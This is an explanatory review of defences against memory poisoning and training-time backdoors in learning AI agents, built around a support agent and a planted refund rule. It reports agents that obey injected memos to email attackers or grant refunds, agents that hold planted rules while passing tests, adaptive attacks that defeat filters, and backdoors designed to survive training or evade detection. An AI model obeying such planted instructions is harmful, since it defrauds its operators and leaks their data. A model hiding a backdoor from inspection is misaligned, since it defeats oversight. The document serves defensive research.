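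Nine open-weight models each went through 40 attack runs with no defence and 40 with each defence. An equal number of control runs without an attack brought the total to 5,040. "RAG" in the table stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a document store before it answers.

| Defence | Where it acts | What it does | Attack success, all nine models | Attack success, seven models with repeatable results |
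|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | User's message | Removes parts that seem irrelevant | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | User's message | Looks for injection patterns with a small classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG Sanitiser | Retrieved documents | Applies the same classifier to each document | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG LLM Judge | Retrieved documents | Asks a 1.5-billion-parameter model whether each document is malicious | 88.9% | 100% |
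| Prompt Hardening | Agent's instructions | Adds four security rules | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox | Agent's tools | Removes the tool that reads stored values | 11.1% | 0% |

Minimiser and Sanitiser failed because they checked the user's message, but the rule arrived in a document. A better classifier would also have missed the rule if it checked only the user's message. Companies often use guard models such as Llama Guard to check user messages in the same way.

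RAG Sanitiser received the memo in all 360 attack runs and never removed it. Its developer built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the memo's formal regulatory language was unlike the injections among them. RAG LLM Judge also passed the memo every time. It gave reasons for approving the harmless documents but left the reason blank for the memo, which suggests its model was too weak for the task.

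Prompt Hardening included an instruction never to email an address that the user had not supplied in the current session. Seven models sent the email anyway, and their replies generally described the stored rule as a policy or requirement. The apparent improvement to 77.8% comes entirely from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and Leong could not later reproduce that model's undefended result.

Memory Sandbox stops the agent from reading its saved rules, without trying to detect malicious ones. The agent can still save rules and list their names. With the sandbox on, eight of the nine models never sent the email. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had declined to send it when no defence was running, but when it couldn't read its saved rules, it found the memo again in the document store and obeyed it in all 40 runs. That result did not reproduce either, but three other models that Leong ran through Amazon's cloud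 service also went back to the document store. With the sandbox on, the attack worked in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 on GPT-OSS-120B and 13 on GLM-5.

A further experiment with GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini showed how to block this detour. With only the recall tool removed, GPT-5.1 went back to the documents and sent the email in 74.7% of runs. When Leong also removed document search, neither model sent it in any of 905 runs. When the recall tool stayed in place but returned no results, neither model searched the documents again, so returning nothing may be safer than removing the tool. These runs used a memory tool with a fault that Leong later corrected, so the exact rates are uncertain.

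The sandbox is too restrictive for an agent that is supposed to learn. If the shop stopped its agent from reading old conversations, there would be little point in storing them. Leong also tried keeping the recall tool but removing unauthorised email addresses and forwarding instructions from the text it returned, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on three models. However, an attacker could get past this filter by disguising an address, and the filter would miss the refund rule, which contains neither an address nor a forwarding instruction.

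The experiment's 5,040 runs cover a narrow range of cases. Leong chose models that were already vulnerable, six of them from the Qwen family, and almost every combination of model and defence gave the same outcome in all 40 runs. The document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent could hardly avoid the attack.

### Stronger judges and stronger agents

Screening at the retrieval layer seems to have failed because the judges were weak. A 7-billion-parameter judge did no better than the smaller one, missing the memo in all 120 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and wrongly flagged none of 50 harmless compliance documents.

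Leong tested these judges outside an agent, in trials that repeated the same memo and ten harmless documents. A rule that sends company email to an unknown outside address is also fairly easy to suspect. A judge would need the shop's actual policy to recognise that the refund rule is false, though the shop could supply it.

Whether a warning in the prompt works also depends on the model. Leong told GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini that memory was untrusted and that they should ignore any email rules in it. GPT-5.1 followed the warning in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini sent the attacker the email in all 50. Labelling the recalled text as unvalidated, without an explicit prohibition, had no effect on either model.

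### Storing a rule and acting on it

Leong mainly argues that storing a malicious instruction and later acting on it are separate failures. In the six-defence experiment, the agent saved the instruction in every attack run, whatever the defence. Memory Sandbox protected the agent by removing its recall tool but left the instruction in memory, so the attack could resume if someone restored the tool.

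A second experiment, on 29 versions of commercial models, shows how an agent can seem safe while it carries a planted rule. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's address in all 40 of its runs and never sent an email there. The final request had asked only for a draft, though, and had supplied nothing to put in it. Leong then gave the model some project news and asked it to send the update. It copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also scored zero, did so in 5 and 6 of 20. (An earlier version of the study reported much lower rates for commercial models, because a fault in the memory tool had discarded the rule.)

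Whether an agent sends email to the attacker seems to depend on how the saved record is worded. In some runs GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 saved a plain instruction to forward email, and in others they saved a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the attacker's address. They sent the attacker the email in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain instruction and in none of the other 23. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the address in a few runs, always inside a security warning.

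A defender therefore has to check the agent's memory as well as its actions. If the shop tests its agent only with questions about delivery times, the refund rule can stay in memory undetected.

### Comparing records with one another

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues developed, looks for the record that disagrees with the others. The agent retrieves several records, and its model works out separately how each one would lead it to handle the request. The defence reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of steps, ρᵢ, and scores how far that chain departs from the full set P. It keeps record mᵢ only if

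S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. If three honest records lead from damage to a return and then a refund, a planted record that leads straight to a refund stands out. The defence saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison and MINJA, on agents running on GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model.

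| Attack and task | What the figure counts | Undefended | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | Planted records retrieved | 100% | 0% to 2.1% |
| AgentPoison, health records | Attack succeeds end to end | 100% | 6.4% to 36.2% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | Attack succeeds end to end | 28.2% to 53.8% | 18.0% to 42.9% |
| MINJA, exam questions | Attack succeeds after all interactions | 66.3% to 66.7% | 23.3% to 25.6% |

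The claim in the paper's summary that the defence cuts attack success by over 95% fits the first row much better than the others. On general questions, the end-to-end improvement was 5 to 19 percentage points. The defence's effect on tasks without an attack was also uneven. Accuracy on ordinary health-record questions ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 11.7, while accuracy on general questions rose in three of four set-ups.

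Retrieving more records helped the defence. In one health-record set-up, end-to-end attack success fell from 42.13% with two records to 4.25% with eight. In Sunil and colleagues' undefended agent, retrieving more had allowed the attack to succeed again, but here the extra records also give the defence more honest reasoning to compare.

The method works only if most of the retrieved records are benign. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is benign, but this does not guarantee that most of the records retrieved for a particular request will be. In the toaster example, the planted record was the only one of three about damage, and the other two did not address refunds. When the agent retrieves only one record, there is nothing to compare it with, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that adapts A-MemGuard, skips the check.

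An attacker can also supply the majority of the records. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker injects few records but fails against FARMA, an attack that fills the store with forged records that agree with one another. The shop's own agent might create this majority for the attacker. Once it has recorded a hundred toaster refunds made without a return, an accurate record of the real policy would be the outlier.

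### Watching for departures from the request

Liu and colleagues noticed that an agent pays less attention to the user's original request as a task goes on, and that planted records speed up this decline. Their defence, MIND, looks for records that pull the agent away from that request.

MIND runs a frozen Llama model on the task up to and including each retrieved record, and takes the model's internal state at that point. A small network compresses this state, together with the state for the original request, into 64 numbers. Training moves honest cases closer to the request and poisoned ones further away. A classifier then accepts a record only if it falls on the safe side of several boundaries at once.

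Liu and colleagues trained MIND on examples of AgentPoison and tested it on the same attack with different triggers. They also ran the other defences. The table shows their results on general questions, averaged over four models.

| Defence | Planted records retrieved | Agent influenced, once retrieved | Wrong final answers | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 72.8% | 55.9% | 23.1 |
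| Small classifier | 46.1% | 76.8% | 31.6% | 22.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 36.1% | 67.6% | 31.8% | 22.3 |
| Monitor of users' requests | 45.6% | 73.8% | 33.5% | 32.2 |
| Model judge | 33.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 29.1 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5% | 61.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 |
| MIND | 19.6% | 33.9% | 31.3% | 23.1 |

MIND did best on the first two measures and added almost no time. A-MemGuard more than tripled the time per task because it needs extra reasoning for every record. Its gains were much smaller than in its developers' own tests.

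Wrong answers fell almost as far with the small classifier as with MIND, even though the classifier barely changed how often the agent retrieved planted records or how often those records influenced it. Liu and colleagues count every wrong final answer, including ordinary mistakes, so this measure is probably a poor guide to how well a defence stops the attack.

They also tested MINJA, which MIND had not seen in training. Without a defence, 49.7% of the attacker's queries planted a record. A-MemGuard reduced this to 15.2% and MIND to 4.3%. The plain model judge did better, at 1.2%, as did the monitor that reads only users' requests, at 0.5%. MINJA's attacker has to put the misleading explanation in a request, where the monitor can detect it. The monitor did almost nothing against AgentPoison, whose attacker writes directly to the memory. As in Leong's experiment, the filter's position mattered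 at least as much as its sophistication.

Removing a bad record doesn't give the agent the correct information. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, MIND removed the planted text and left the agent with passages about hair and a fried onion dish. The agent answered correctly from general knowledge, but a model's general knowledge doesn't include the shop's refund policy.

The refund rule also shows a gap in the idea behind MIND. When a customer asks for her money back on a dented toaster, an agent following the planted rule does what she asked, and the shop bears the loss. Liu and colleagues mention fraudulent refunds as a danger, but they tested question answering, where the planted records worked against the user.

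### Attackers who can adapt

AgentPoison and MINJA both predate A-MemGuard and MIND, and Leong used one fixed text, so the attackers in these tests knew nothing about the defence, even though the defenders knew something about the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reversed this order by adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Their automated attacks generate a text, score the result, keep what works and try again. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for weaknesses.

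The reported success rates of attacks against most of the 12 defences were originally near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, two defences used prompts that mark trusted text or repeat the user's request. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised that to over 95%.

The researchers didn't test memory defences, and they gave themselves plenty of computing power, so their result can't be used as a success rate for the shop. But it does show that a low success rate for a fixed attack is weak evidence of security. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks on memory also improve with practice. Leong cites another adaptive attack, Trojan Hippo, which succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini, whereas the fixed memo worked in 6 of 10 runs. The set-ups differ, so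 adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

The shop's attacker can get feedback without special access. He can complain about a kettle, see whether the refund arrives, and change his wording next time. If the defence compares records, he can send several complaints that agree with each other. A team that wants a realistic test should let its testers see how the filter works and give them many attempts.

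### What a reviewer can do with the alarms

Even a filter that resists adaptation can produce more alarms than anyone can use. Suppose an agent's memory holds 1,000,000 records, 100 of them malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 malicious records and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
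| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

sb / ( sb + f(1 − b) )

where s is the share of malicious records that the filter catches, f is the share of honest records that it flags, and b is the share of all records that are malicious. Here that gives 0.94%, or about one real alarm in 106. At two minutes per record, a reviewer would need more than eight working weeks to read them all, and would have to recognise the refund rule on sight after a hundred false alarms in a row.

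For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest record in 10,500. The published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. Even if Leong's 50 harmless trials had used 50 different documents, a judge that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 6%, which would mean nearly 60,000 false alarms in this memory. Leong reports much higher rates for a detector that flags an agent when it reads its memory and then sends something out, with false alarms on 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless tasks across 13 models. Deshmukh and Das add in *MemShield* that existing defences don't guarantee a limit on false alarms that holds when the underlying model changes.

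If a second filter had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, running it on the flagged records would leave about 90 malicious and 100 honest ones flagged, few enough for a person to read in a working day. But two filters that both classify records by their wording are likely to misclassify the same ones.

The reviewer can do better by reading a flagged record that could change a payment before one about opening hours, and a record that the agent retrieves daily before one it has never used. Looking at groups of records also helps. Deshmukh and Das screen metadata, the information about a record rather than its content, because a coordinated attack can show up there. Forty similar refund stories from three new accounts are suspicious even if each story is believable. The quickest check for the refund rule itself is to compare each flagged record with the shop's written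 policy.

Deleting every flagged record without review would remove only 1% of the honest records, but it could still help the attacker. A filter tuned to catch false refund rules is likely to flag a disproportionate number of honest conversations about refunds, including those in which the customer sent the damaged goods back first. Those records are the most likely to outscore a planted one when another customer reports a dented toaster, so deleting them would make it easier for the agent to retrieve any of the five malicious records that the filter missed.

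## Inspecting a change of weights

A false record that gets past a filter can end up in training data. Once a developer has trained on it, a reviewer checking the update has only the old weights, the new weights and the difference between them.

That difference is large even for a small model. A typical adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B contains about 18 million numbers, and no single one represents refunds. A rule is spread across many of them, mixed with everything else the model learned from the conversations. Harmless training also changes the same weights. Even two developers who use identical clean data get different weights if they start from different random numbers.

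Someone who downloads an adapter can at least compare the adapted model with a fixed base model. In continual learning, the natural reference is the previous version of the model, which has already learned from customers. If last week's update added the refund rule, the reference already contains it, and this week's comparison won't show it as a change.

### How unevenly an update changes the model

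Poisoning may still leave a statistical trace. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, looked for one in adapters that label users' prompts as injections or as benign, much like the filters in the previous section. The backdoor made an adapter label any injection as benign if a short trigger phrase came before it. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the backdoor worked every time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the adapter matched a clean adapter's 95.7% accuracy on ordinary prompts.

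An adapter stores its change to each weight matrix m as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Lelle measures the size of that change as

sₘ = ‖BₘAₘ‖_F / √( d_in · d_out )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the matrix. This gives the typical change to a single weight in matrix m. The detector's score is the standard deviation of sₘ over all the matrices, 196 of them in the Qwen models, so it measures how unevenly training changed the model.

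The table also shows AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rank is the width of the thin matrices, which sets how much an adapter can store.

| Model and rank | Clean and poisoned adapters | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁴) | Poisoned scores (× 10⁻⁴) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
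| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 16 | 4 and 30 | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 8 | 3 and 3 | 0.775 to 0.813 | 0.829 to 0.855 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 32 | 3 and 3 | 1.255 to 1.281 | 1.304 to 1.343 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16 | 4 and 19 | 0.578 to 0.632 | 0.573 to 0.642 | 0.645 |

In the first row, the scores separate the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but the gap between the two groups is small. By the reported figures, it is about a third of the spread of the clean scores, though Lelle describes it as about ten times that spread. There were only four clean adapters, and a fifth could easily have scored above the lowest poisoned one.

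The score may also measure something other than a backdoor. Lelle trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work, and all three scored above every clean adapter. The adapters with 5 and 10 also scored above the average for adapters with 15, where the backdoor had begun to work. Possibly the score rises whenever some examples contradict the rest, as an injection labelled benign does. A warning about failed poisoning would be useful, but a few honest labelling mistakes in a batch might also trigger it.

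On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting numbers affected the score more than the poison did. Poisoning raised the score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of one on the larger model. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The attack also needed fewer poisoned examples there, succeeding reliably with 15 instead of 23.

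On Llama 3.2 1B, the same score did little better than guessing, while four other statistics perfectly separated the three poisoned adapters from the three clean ones. A meaningless statistic would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so some perfect scores could arise by chance when many statistics are tried.

Thresholds didn't transfer between ranks either. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. To use this method, a defender therefore has to train a set of clean adapters for each base model and rank, with several random starts. That is feasible for a team that checks downloads against one fixed model, but for a product like Composer, whose weights change every few hours, the calibration might have to be redone for each release.

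### Probing an adapter with many phrases

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter. It puts each phrase from a prepared list, or battery, in front of known injections, and records the share r_p that the adapter calls benign after phrase p. It then computes the average of these shares and the gap between the highest share and the average:

gap = max(r_p) − mean(r_p)

A large gap or a high average counts as a warning. A large gap means one phrase works far better than the others, as would happen with a narrow backdoor. A high average means the adapter responds to many phrases.

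The trigger was a citation of a technical standard. When the battery contained other citations from the same series, both measures flagged all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the four clean ones, even when Lelle left out the exact trigger. Without any citations from that series, the gap flagged 25 of the poisoned adapters and the average flagged 26. All the adapters they missed had weak backdoors. The same thresholds also correctly classified small samples of adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which makes this the more portable of the two methods.

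It is hard to know which phrases to include, because models can learn different triggers from the same poisoned examples. A strongly poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B adapter responded to other citations from the series 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other bodies only 17%. Llama had mostly learned the first word of the trigger, and responded at least 85% of the time to a nonsense phrase that began with the same letters.

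Lelle then tried a longer trigger made of common words. With no similar phrase in the battery, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it did not distinguish them. The average detected two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was borderline. With the full battery, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, so the warning threshold of 0.025 that Lelle recommends for every model size would have raised a false alarm.

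A two-label classifier is also unusually easy to probe, because it can make only one harmful mistake. A support agent can refund the wrong person, change an address or reveal an order, so a defender would need to know which of these to count. If the refund backdoor depends on a detail of the order, testing many opening phrases won't trigger it.

### Comparing one update with the next

A developer who trains the agent can also compare each update with the one before. An update that changes the weights in an unusual way might be poisoned. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) works out when this comparison is reliable.

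Their model receives data in batches, called tasks. After batch t, it chooses weights w_t that fit the new data without moving too far from the previous weights:

w_t = argmin over w of { L_t(w) + ½ ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_{H_t} }

L_t(w) is the average error on batch t, and the matrix H_t sets how costly it is to move in each direction. A large H_t protects what the model already knows but makes it slower to learn. The attacker sees the current model and the batch, and adds a disturbance η_t to the data. The two sides then play a game:

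min over H_t, max over η_t, of R_t(w_t), where E‖η_t‖² ≤ M

R_t is the model's total error on all the tasks so far, minus the error of the best single model for them. M limits the average squared size of the disturbance. The defender wants R_t to shrink towards zero as tasks accumulate, and the attacker wants to prevent this.

The outcome depends on how the attacker behaves over T tasks. A frequent attack poisons a constant share of the tasks, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number however long training lasts. An unbounded attack has a budget M that grows at least as fast as T. A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction, while a non-shifted attack adds disturbances that average to zero.

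| Attack | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No guarantee that the model will converge |
| Frequent, non-shifted and unbounded | No guarantee that the model will converge |
| Infrequent, of any size or direction | Converges if the defender compares successive updates |
| Frequent, non-shifted and bounded | Converges, and faster with a specially chosen H_t |

The first two rows describe a limit on defence. The theorem proves that, for some learning problems, no choice of H_t can guarantee convergence. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that no defence succeeds, because it does not rule out success on other problems or defences that use information from outside the game.

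The refund rule is a shifted attack. If the attacker's complaints reach every round of training, it is also frequent, which puts the shop in the first row. Hu and Duan explain that frequent, consistent poisoning looks statistically the same as a real change in the data, so a steady stream of refunds without returns looks like a change in the shop's policy. The manager can tell the difference by reading the written policy or checking who sent the complaints, but the equations include neither the policy nor the senders.

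For infrequent attacks, the defence has to deal with an ambiguity. A large change in the weights might come from a poisoned batch, or from a clean batch that corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan's score combines two successive changes so as to cancel the influence of everything before them:

d_t = ‖ D¹_t (w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²_t (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}) ‖

The matrices D¹_t and D²_t are computed from H and the curvature of the error, which is how sharply the error rises as the weights move. If d_t is several times its recent average, the system discards both updates, since either could be the poisoned one, and goes back to w_{t−2}.

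In tests, two image classifiers were each trained on 100 batches, ten of them poisoned. The score exposed every attack. One classifier's accuracy looked stable under attack.

The proof covers a simpler case, with a linear model, the same underlying truth in every batch, and an attacker who changes only the labels. With K poisoned batches, the final error is at most on the order of K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted chance that the system ever flags a clean pair of updates.

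The full method also stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p trainable weights. For the adapter's 18 million weights, that would be about a thousand trillion numbers. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation whose storage grows in proportion to p, which is the only realistic version for a language model.

When most batches may be poisoned, discarding suspicious updates would leave almost nothing to learn from. The other defence is therefore designed for the case where every batch is poisoned. It sets H_t to protect the directions in which a small change in the data moves the model most, so the attacker can no longer concentrate the damage on one weak direction. But this works only if the attacker's disturbances average out to zero, and the disturbances from the refund rule never do.

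The game also assumes an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general, whereas the shop's attacker wants it to work well at everything except returns. Hu and Duan did not test backdoors, and their results don't rule out one that moves the weights too little to affect the score.

### Comparing activations before and after training

Weights matter only through what they make a model compute, so a defender can run the same text or image through the old and new models and compare their activations, the intermediate values inside each layer.

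*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses the change of weights to decide whether to keep an update. The attacker controls one batch of training images, which he corrupts, for example by blurring them, and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. The corruption made a classifier worse at what it learned both before and after that batch. When the researchers trained a model on all the data at once, the same corruption did not affect the classes outside the corrupted batch.

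The defence has four steps:

1. The system saves the model before it trains on a new batch.
2. After training, it runs that batch through both versions, averages the activations and measures how far apart they are in each layer.
3. It adds up these distances from layer to layer. The total rises faster for a poisoned batch, and the system records the steepness as an angle β.
4. If β exceeds a threshold α, the system restores the saved model and skips the batch.

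Pawlak and colleagues call the distances task vectors. The term usually refers to differences between two sets of weights, but their algorithm computes the distances from activations.

The developer sets the threshold α using one early batch that they assume is clean. The system trains on this batch several times from different random starts, and α is, for example, the 90th percentile or the maximum of the resulting angles. The 90th percentile would be a poor choice when few batches are poisoned, because about one in ten clean runs would exceed it. In the mix that Pawlak and colleagues prepared for their evaluation, 92% of tasks were clean. If every clean task behaved like the first, 100 tasks would produce about nine false alarms and at most eight real ones.

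A threshold set early may also become unreliable over time. A shop that starts selling furniture will have conversations unlike any before, and training on them could change the activations as much as poisoned data would. A false refund conversation also reads like a real one, unlike a blurred image, which is visibly different from a clean one.

A language model's activations can reveal something about the content of an update as well as its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They measured the difference in activations on the first few words of unrelated text, then added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. The model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A developer could use this method to discover that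 an adapter sold for summarising emails had learned about refunds. However, the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. A live agent's data is already a mixture, so a few planted conversations would probably leave a much fainter trace.

Lelle found where a backdoor acts by replacing some of a poisoned adapter's activations with those of a clean adapter on prompts containing the trigger. Replacing the output of one type of matrix in four of the 28 layers cut the attack's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%. Another type of matrix had changed more during poisoning, but replacing its output cut the rate only to 10.0%, so the weights that change most don't always contribute most to the attack. The method requires a clean adapter trained on the same data, and anyone who had one could use it instead of the poisoned adapter.

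### Searching for the trigger

A scanner tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. Neural Cleanse, a scanner first built for image classifiers, looks for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer. Lelle adapted it to text by trying short random phrases and improving the best ones. The adapted scanner separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones.

STRIP, another older method, mixes an input with unrelated material and checks whether the answer stays the same. It assumes that a trigger keeps the answer fixed, so it treats an unusually steady answer as suspicious. On the same six adapters, STRIP as published ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, so a defender using it would have rejected the clean ones. The clean adapters confidently labelled the injections whatever text followed them, while the poisoned adapters' answers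 varied between following the trigger and following the added text.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scanner that uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change the model's outputs and attention (the weight it gives to each earlier word) in the way a trigger does. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a model through a commercial service can't run it.

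A scanner of this kind also needs a trigger to find, and the refund rule in its plain form has no hidden one.

### Backdoors that outlast later training

Continual learning might protect a model by overwriting old backdoors. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found some support for this in image classifiers that learned one group of classes after another. Three existing attacks, planted during the first task, weakened as the classifier learned more.

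They then designed two attacks to persist through later training. In the blind attack, the attacker alters the code that calculates the training error, and the developer uses that code for every task. In the latent attack, the attacker controls training for only one task and does not interfere with later training. He puts the backdoor in the neurons he estimates matter most to that task, because these tend to stay stable during later training. In one test, the stable neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons.

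Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack on six continual-learning algorithms, two types of network and three image datasets. Its average success rates ranged from 82% to 95%. Some of the algorithms limit changes to important weights and others replay old data, but neither approach removed the backdoor. Algorithms that keep a model from forgetting what it has learned may also help preserve a backdoor.

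They also ran the latent attack against two defences:

- **SentiNet** assumes that a backdoored classifier relies on one visible region of the image. It finds the region that most influenced the answer and pastes it onto other images. If they all then get the same label, the region probably contains a trigger.
- **I-BAU** assumes that a small change to the input can imitate the trigger. It searches for the change that does the most damage, trains the model to resist it, and repeats.

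The attacker added a term to the training error to defeat each defence. Against SentiNet, the term made the classifier appear to look at the same region with and without the trigger. Against I-BAU, the attacker found a likely imitation of the trigger in advance and trained the model to resist it, leaving the real trigger intact. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to only 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. These figures come from one network, one set of images and one learning algorithm.

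This evidence applies only partly to agents. The tests all used image classifiers, except for those on one language model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The latent attack succeeded on that model 93.4% of the time on average. SentiNet has no direct equivalent for an agent, because an agent's trigger may be a combination of facts from an order and its output is a series of actions.

The attacker also needs much more access than a customer has, closer to that of a supplier of adapters or training code, who can choose where a backdoor goes and train it against known defences. Someone who only contributes conversations is closer to the older attacks, whose backdoors faded. But the shop can't count on this, since the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted through data alone survived further clean training. The classifiers in the older attacks also had to learn new classes with every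 task, whereas a support agent mostly gets more of the same work, so further training should change its weights less.

### What a malicious trainer can hide

Better inspection will not necessarily find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can hide some backdoors from any test that runs in a feasible amount of time.

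One of their results concerns a defender who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. The trainer adds a hidden signature check to a classifier. Anyone with the secret key can change an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer they want. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The result doesn't rule out finding the check by examining the weights.

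A stronger result covers a defender who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that transforms its inputs with randomly drawn features and trains only the layer on top. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the real data, but secretly draws the random features from a distribution that contains a backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one if continuous learning with errors, the problem of finding a faint hidden pattern in noisy numbers, is as hard as cryptographers believe. It is hard if certain older problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The paper gives a similar construction for small networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither proof covers the large language models that run agents.

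Both results require the attacker to do the training. A customer who sends false complaints chooses only some of the examples, while the developer controls the random numbers, the model's structure and the training code. So the theorem gives the shop no reason to think that his backdoor is undetectable. It is more relevant to a finished adapter from an outside supplier, which could pass every available inspection and still contain a backdoor. The shop could avoid this particular risk by getting the supplier's examples and training its own adapter with its own random numbers.

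Inspecting a change of weights can miss poisoning even when the attacker hasn't tried to hide it there. Lelle's adapters came from ordinary training on poisoned data, with no cryptography and no attempt to hide anything in the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one.

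## Testing the agent's behaviour after each update

A defender who can't tell from the weights whether an update is poisoned can still run the agent and see what it does. Most developers already run capability tests before release, which score the agent on tasks with known answers, and safety tests, which check that it refuses what it should. The shop might test its agent on 500 invented customers, check that it refunds the right ones, and try to talk it into revealing somebody's address.

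The test results describe the agent as it was when tested. If the agent saves a new memory record that afternoon, the next customer deals with a version that nobody has tested.

### The tested version and the one in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument about weights. Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so a test result holds until the next release. If the model keeps learning from its users, the weights in use six months later are no longer the ones that passed the evaluation. In the article's hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses dangerous requests when tested. Users then push back on its refusals, mostly for honest reasons, and the assistant learns that people who push back usually have legitimate requests. It gradually refuses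 less, although nobody has attacked it.

The article excludes stored memories from its argument because a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference matters more for repair than for testing. A memory record can take effect as soon as the agent saves it, whereas Cursor at least evaluates each new version of Composer before users get it.

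*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to memory. Automated tools such as Petri can test a new model in thousands of scenarios, but they can't easily give it months of experience. The post credits Alex Mallen with observing that a developer could invent a memory of the right size, but that the chains of cause and effect that form during real use would be much harder to invent. In the shop, a refund in March might become a lesson in April and shape a hundred refunds in May, each leaving its own record. A tester who loads 5,000 unconnected conversations matches the size of that memory but leaves out the links between its records.

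Both pieces suggest ways to narrow the gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on how far an agent may drift from the version that passed, with an automatic retest when it goes too far, but doesn't say how to measure the distance. One simple way is to keep n fixed requests and count how many the agent now decides differently:

Dₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ aₜ(xᵢ) ≠ a₀(xᵢ) ]

Here a₀(xᵢ) is the tested version's decision on request xᵢ, aₜ(xᵢ) is the current version's decision, and the bracket is 1 when they differ. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 2%, more than 20 changed decisions would trigger a full retest.

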